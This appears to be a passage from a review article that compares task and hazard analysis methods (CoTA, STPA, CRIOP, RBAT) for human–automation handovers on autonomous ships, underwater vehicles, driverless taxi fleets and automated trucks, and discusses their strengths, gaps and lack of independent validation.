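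CoTA could supply the missing analysis, since it would require the team to decide which tasks belong to the operator and what information each task needs. But the workshop is not fully independent support for this approach, because Stig Ole Johnsen, who co-wrote both *Estelle* papers, also worked on the CoTA of the Florø ferry.

CRIOP can add events that a CoTA may miss, such as the fire in the control centre. The Florø emergency procedure starts with a problem on the ferry and assumes that the operator is at a functioning desk. A fire ashore could cut the operator off from every ship at once. An analyst could build a CoTA for that event, but someone has to suggest it first, and people who work in control rooms are well placed to do so.

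A workshop still depends on what participants believe they would do. In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) went further and simulated a chain of emergencies on an uncrewed river ferry: a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection to shore. Exercises like this can show how long people actually take.

### RBAT and the strength of safeguards

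RBAT starts much like a task analysis. The analyst divides a voyage into phases, operations, functions and finally control actions, and names the human or software agent that performs or supervises each action. IMO's MASS Code now defines agents and control actions in nearly the same words. The analyst then considers how each action could fail, how bad the worst outcome would be and which safeguards could prevent it.

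The risk level combines the severity of the worst outcome with the effectiveness of the safeguards. It doesn't require a failure rate, which is an advantage when data are scarce, but this also means it cannot replace a collision probability.

EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) covers three hypothetical fleets: three uncrewed coastal cargo ships, ten small uncrewed passenger ferries, and three larger ferries with a crewed bridge and machinery controlled from shore. DNV's own experts tested RBAT in workshops. They concluded that it could identify and address the key challenges of autonomous ships but needed changes to better distinguish the risk levels of different scenarios.

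Much of the later work went into judging whether a safeguard is independent of the system that failed. For example, if a ship's navigation software loses track of the ship's position and the fallback is to hold position using the same satellite receiver, the fallback adds little protection. Treating it as independent is the same mistake as counting an operator and an alarm as two separate barriers, and CoTA can help expose it.

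The updated guidance also covers two vessels entering demanding phases of their voyages at the same time, which a CoTA of a single encounter does not.

### A late handover recorded in four ways

Suppose an autonomous ship is on a collision course, and its software cannot find a safe manoeuvre and hands the problem to the operator 6 minutes before the vessels would meet. In the earlier example, the operator needed 3 minutes to notice an alert and 5 to assess the situation, so this handover comes too late even for an attentive person. Porathe warns in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that operators who seldom need to intervene may lose their skills and their "ship sense".

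The four methods would record the hazard roughly as follows.

| Method | Entry |
|---|---|
| CoTA | The ship sends a warning (A) and the operator notices it (I). These are linked interface tasks, and the warning triggers the planning of a new path. The failure is "the ship does not send the warning in time". |
| STPA | The operator takes control too late to avoid a collision. A possible cause is late feedback, because the software kept searching for a solution. The ship must therefore warn the operator a set number of minutes before the vessels would meet. |
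| CRIOP | At this point in the scenario, operators say they could not understand the situation in 6 minutes. The review recommends an earlier alarm and a clearer display. |
| RBAT | The action "warn the operator" fails in the open-sea phase. The worst outcome is a collision. The remaining safeguard is an automatic stop, which gets little credit if it relies on the same software. |

The plans in CoTA contain no durations, so the analyst has to add the words "in time". An analyst using STPA has to ask about timing for every command, and so is less likely to overlook it. However, the STPA entry looks like an operator error until the fourth step, when the analyst traces it to the ship. The CoTA shows from the start that the ship's warning comes before the operator's response.

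Neither analysis shows that 6 minutes is too short. Participants in a CRIOP review can give an opinion on whether it is, and a simulator trial can test this. RBAT is most useful afterwards, when a designer has a long list of hazards and must decide which to address first.

### From underwater vehicles to driverless taxis

*Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* was the first paper to apply CoTA beyond surface ships, using it for remotely operated vehicles that inspect seabed installations. These vehicles were beginning to do part of the work autonomously while a person monitored them, so control could pass back and forth between the person and the vehicle during a single inspection. The paper also discusses how to turn the task trees into operating procedures.

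Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) then applied the method to driverless taxis in *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They studied a model fleet of 100 to 300 taxis. Remote operators watch the cars and can send them to a safe stopping place, but cannot steer or brake them directly.

The researchers combined four methods. Event sequence diagrams gave them the hazards and consequences, and fault trees helped them find root causes. CoTA and STPA supplied further failures and the ways these could arise. The analysis was large:

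| Part of the analysis | Size |
|---|---|
| Event sequence diagrams | 4 diagrams with more than 100 events |
| CoTA | 16 models with more than 200 tasks |
| Fault trees | 13 top failures, broken down into more than 120 events |
| STPA | 38 control actions and 35 types of feedback |
| Combined result | 43 hazards associated with 912 failure modes |

For the hazard "the operations centre does not detect that a car needs a fallback", the researchers list eight direct failures, such as not noticing a collision, and more than 20 earlier ones. In many of the earlier failures, the car does not send information. One of their main conclusions is that safety depends heavily on reliable communication. They suggest that fleet operators restrict cars to places with a good connection, even if the developer's limits would allow them to go further. A shipowner could apply the same rule to a route.

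Combining CoTA with STPA makes good use of their different strengths, but Ma and colleagues don't separate the failure modes found with each method, so it's unclear how much CoTA contributed. Separate counts would show how many dangerous failures an analyst would miss by using only one method.

The researchers also derived 63 measures for remote operation, from training to shift length. To rank them, they scored each measure for safety impact, cost, time and frequency and multiplied the four scores, with a low product meaning high priority. But a measure with the greatest safety impact (1) and the worst scores for cost, time and frequency (3 each) gets 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is in the lowest priority class. A well-designed operator interface was ranked low priority for this reason. The researchers therefore added a rule that puts every measure with a high safety impact at the top, whatever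 it costs.

### Failures that begin in maintenance

In their 2023 study of the taxi fleet's maintenance centre, Correa-Jullian and colleagues used CoTA to trace latent failures, which do no harm until something else happens. They identified eight ways the centre could fail, including inspecting a car incorrectly and not following the clearance procedure. Any of these could put a faulty car back into service.

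For example, an inspector might misread a diagnostic log and report that a car is fit, and the operations centre might then dispatch it. The CoTA links the report to the centre's reliance on it, so an analyst can trace a later on-road failure back to the inspection.

The next stage of an analysis, rating the risks, can understate latent failures, which cause harm only later. On the risk scale that Ma and colleagues use, wrongly clearing a car after a failed inspection has the lowest severity because it has no immediate consequence. Other factors can still raise the overall risk level, but the low severity pulls it down. An analyst should rate a latent failure by the harm it could eventually cause.

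The UCLA researchers have also used STPA to examine maintenance, in *An STPA-Based Analysis of Automated Driving Systems Fleet Maintenance Activities* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2024). Both studies concern the same kind of fleet, so matching the hazards they identify one by one would be a fairly direct way to compare CoTA with STPA.

### Measuring handovers

Cosmin-Spanoche and colleagues used CoTA to decide what to measure in automated trucks with a safety driver on board. Accident rates reveal a problem only after people have been hurt, and a new system has too few accidents to give a reliable rate. The researchers wanted measures that could reveal a weakness earlier, during simulation and road tests. Four of the measures they proposed are especially relevant to ships.

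| Measure | Definition | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Successful driver-initiated takeovers | Share of attempts in which the driver gains control | Linked tasks in the driver's and truck's trees |
| Alerts not acted on | Share of alerts to which the driver does not respond | Event sequence diagram |
| Takeover time | Time from the truck's request to the driver's first manoeuvre | Literature and system model |
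| Smallest time to collision | How close the truck comes to a collision after the request | Literature and system model |

The success rate shows the value of analysing both agents. A takeover works only if the driver acts and the truck detects the action, so a low rate could point to a fault in the truck instead of a slow driver. But the CoTA did not produce the two measures that would reveal a late handover, so the researchers had to take them from elsewhere, which fits the method's weakness on timing.

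"Alerts not acted on" is a substitute for whether the driver noticed the alert, which is harder to measure. A driver may notice an alert and rightly decide to do nothing. The researchers also propose asking drivers why they took over, which could distinguish takeovers caused by a lack of trust from those caused by a real danger. They report no values for any of these measures in the paper and leave adding STPA to future work.

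### What has come back to ships

Operating procedures are the clearest example of an idea that returned to surface ships. The underwater study discussed them in 2020, and the Florø study produced a full emergency procedure in 2023. Other ideas moved from ships to taxis. The ship version of H-SIA already had fault trees, and the taxi researchers took their stop rules from the Florø study.

No published ship study appears to have combined CoTA with STPA, as the taxi researchers did, or to have given a shipyard or maintenance crew its own task tree. Cheng and colleagues recorded takeover times in the Trondheim simulator, but control centres do not appear to use CoTA-based handover measures in daily service. They could start fairly easily, because their systems can log when an alarm sounds and when an operator takes control. IMO's experience-building phase would be a good opportunity to collect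 such data in the same form from several countries.

### The case for CoTA and the case against it

*Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety*, by CoTA's inventors, gives the main argument for the method, which is that earlier methods dealt poorly with human–software collaboration and a dynamic level of autonomy. Applications of CoTA support this argument to some extent, since analysts have used it to trace failures from one agent to another on ships, in taxi fleets and in trucks.

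Analysts can also use the same trees to write procedures, identify the components a task needs, find sources of failure and study how failures spread, according to the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences. STPA and CRIOP lead more directly to requirements and recommendations, but they give designers a less complete account of who does what and in which order.

None of the road studies appears to report how many hours the analysis took, so the effort can only be inferred from the results. Two hundred tasks can form 19,900 pairs, far too many to check one by one for a missing link. Analysts have to rely on the stop rules and their knowledge of the system, or limit the analysis to the most important tasks, as the Florø team did.

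Chaal and colleagues show how a lack of information about autonomous ships limited STPA, and the same is probably true of CoTA when a design is at an early stage. An analyst cannot draw a link between two systems if nobody has decided how they will communicate. Borrowing tasks from crewed ships helps, but Hoem (2022), in *Risk assessment in the design phase of maritime autonomous ships*, notes that new technology changes how work is done and can create new patterns of risk. For example, an experienced officer can explain how to keep a lookout from a bridge, but may never have had to consider whether a camera image was 10 seconds old.

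STPA may be easier to use for a very early concept, because an analyst can begin with a rough diagram and refine it. It therefore makes sense to start with STPA and add a CoTA once the designers have decided what the ship and its operators will do.

CoTA has had little independent validation. At least one of its inventors took part in each of the underwater, taxi and truck studies described here. Outside researchers such as Liu and Che have used its tasks as a starting point but did not test whether the task list was complete. *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems*, a UCLA dissertation, comes closer to validation, with driving simulator experiments on how drivers and automation work together. But these experiments tested a model of the team's performance in cars, not the task trees of a ship.

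No independent review from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared CoTA with its alternatives. The 2025 review that describes STPA-cog supports sorting human tasks by phase, but it does not test CoTA's central claim that analysing all the agents together reveals failures that separate analyses miss.

Organisations that advise governments have also chosen methods other than CoTA. The research institute MARIN used a goal-based task analysis within IMO's Formal Safety Assessment to study the risks of remotely navigated inland vessels, and identified 11 key risk areas. The Dutch government published the study. EMSA commissioned another method, RBAT. Regulators have therefore gained less experience with CoTA, although these choices do not show that it is worse.

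In a convincing test, separate teams would each use a different method to list the possible failures of the same ship design. The organisers could then run the ship and its operators through simulated voyages and count how many of the failures that occurred each team had listed. They should also record the hours each team spent, since a method that finds a few more failures but takes five times as long may not be the best choice for a small ferry.
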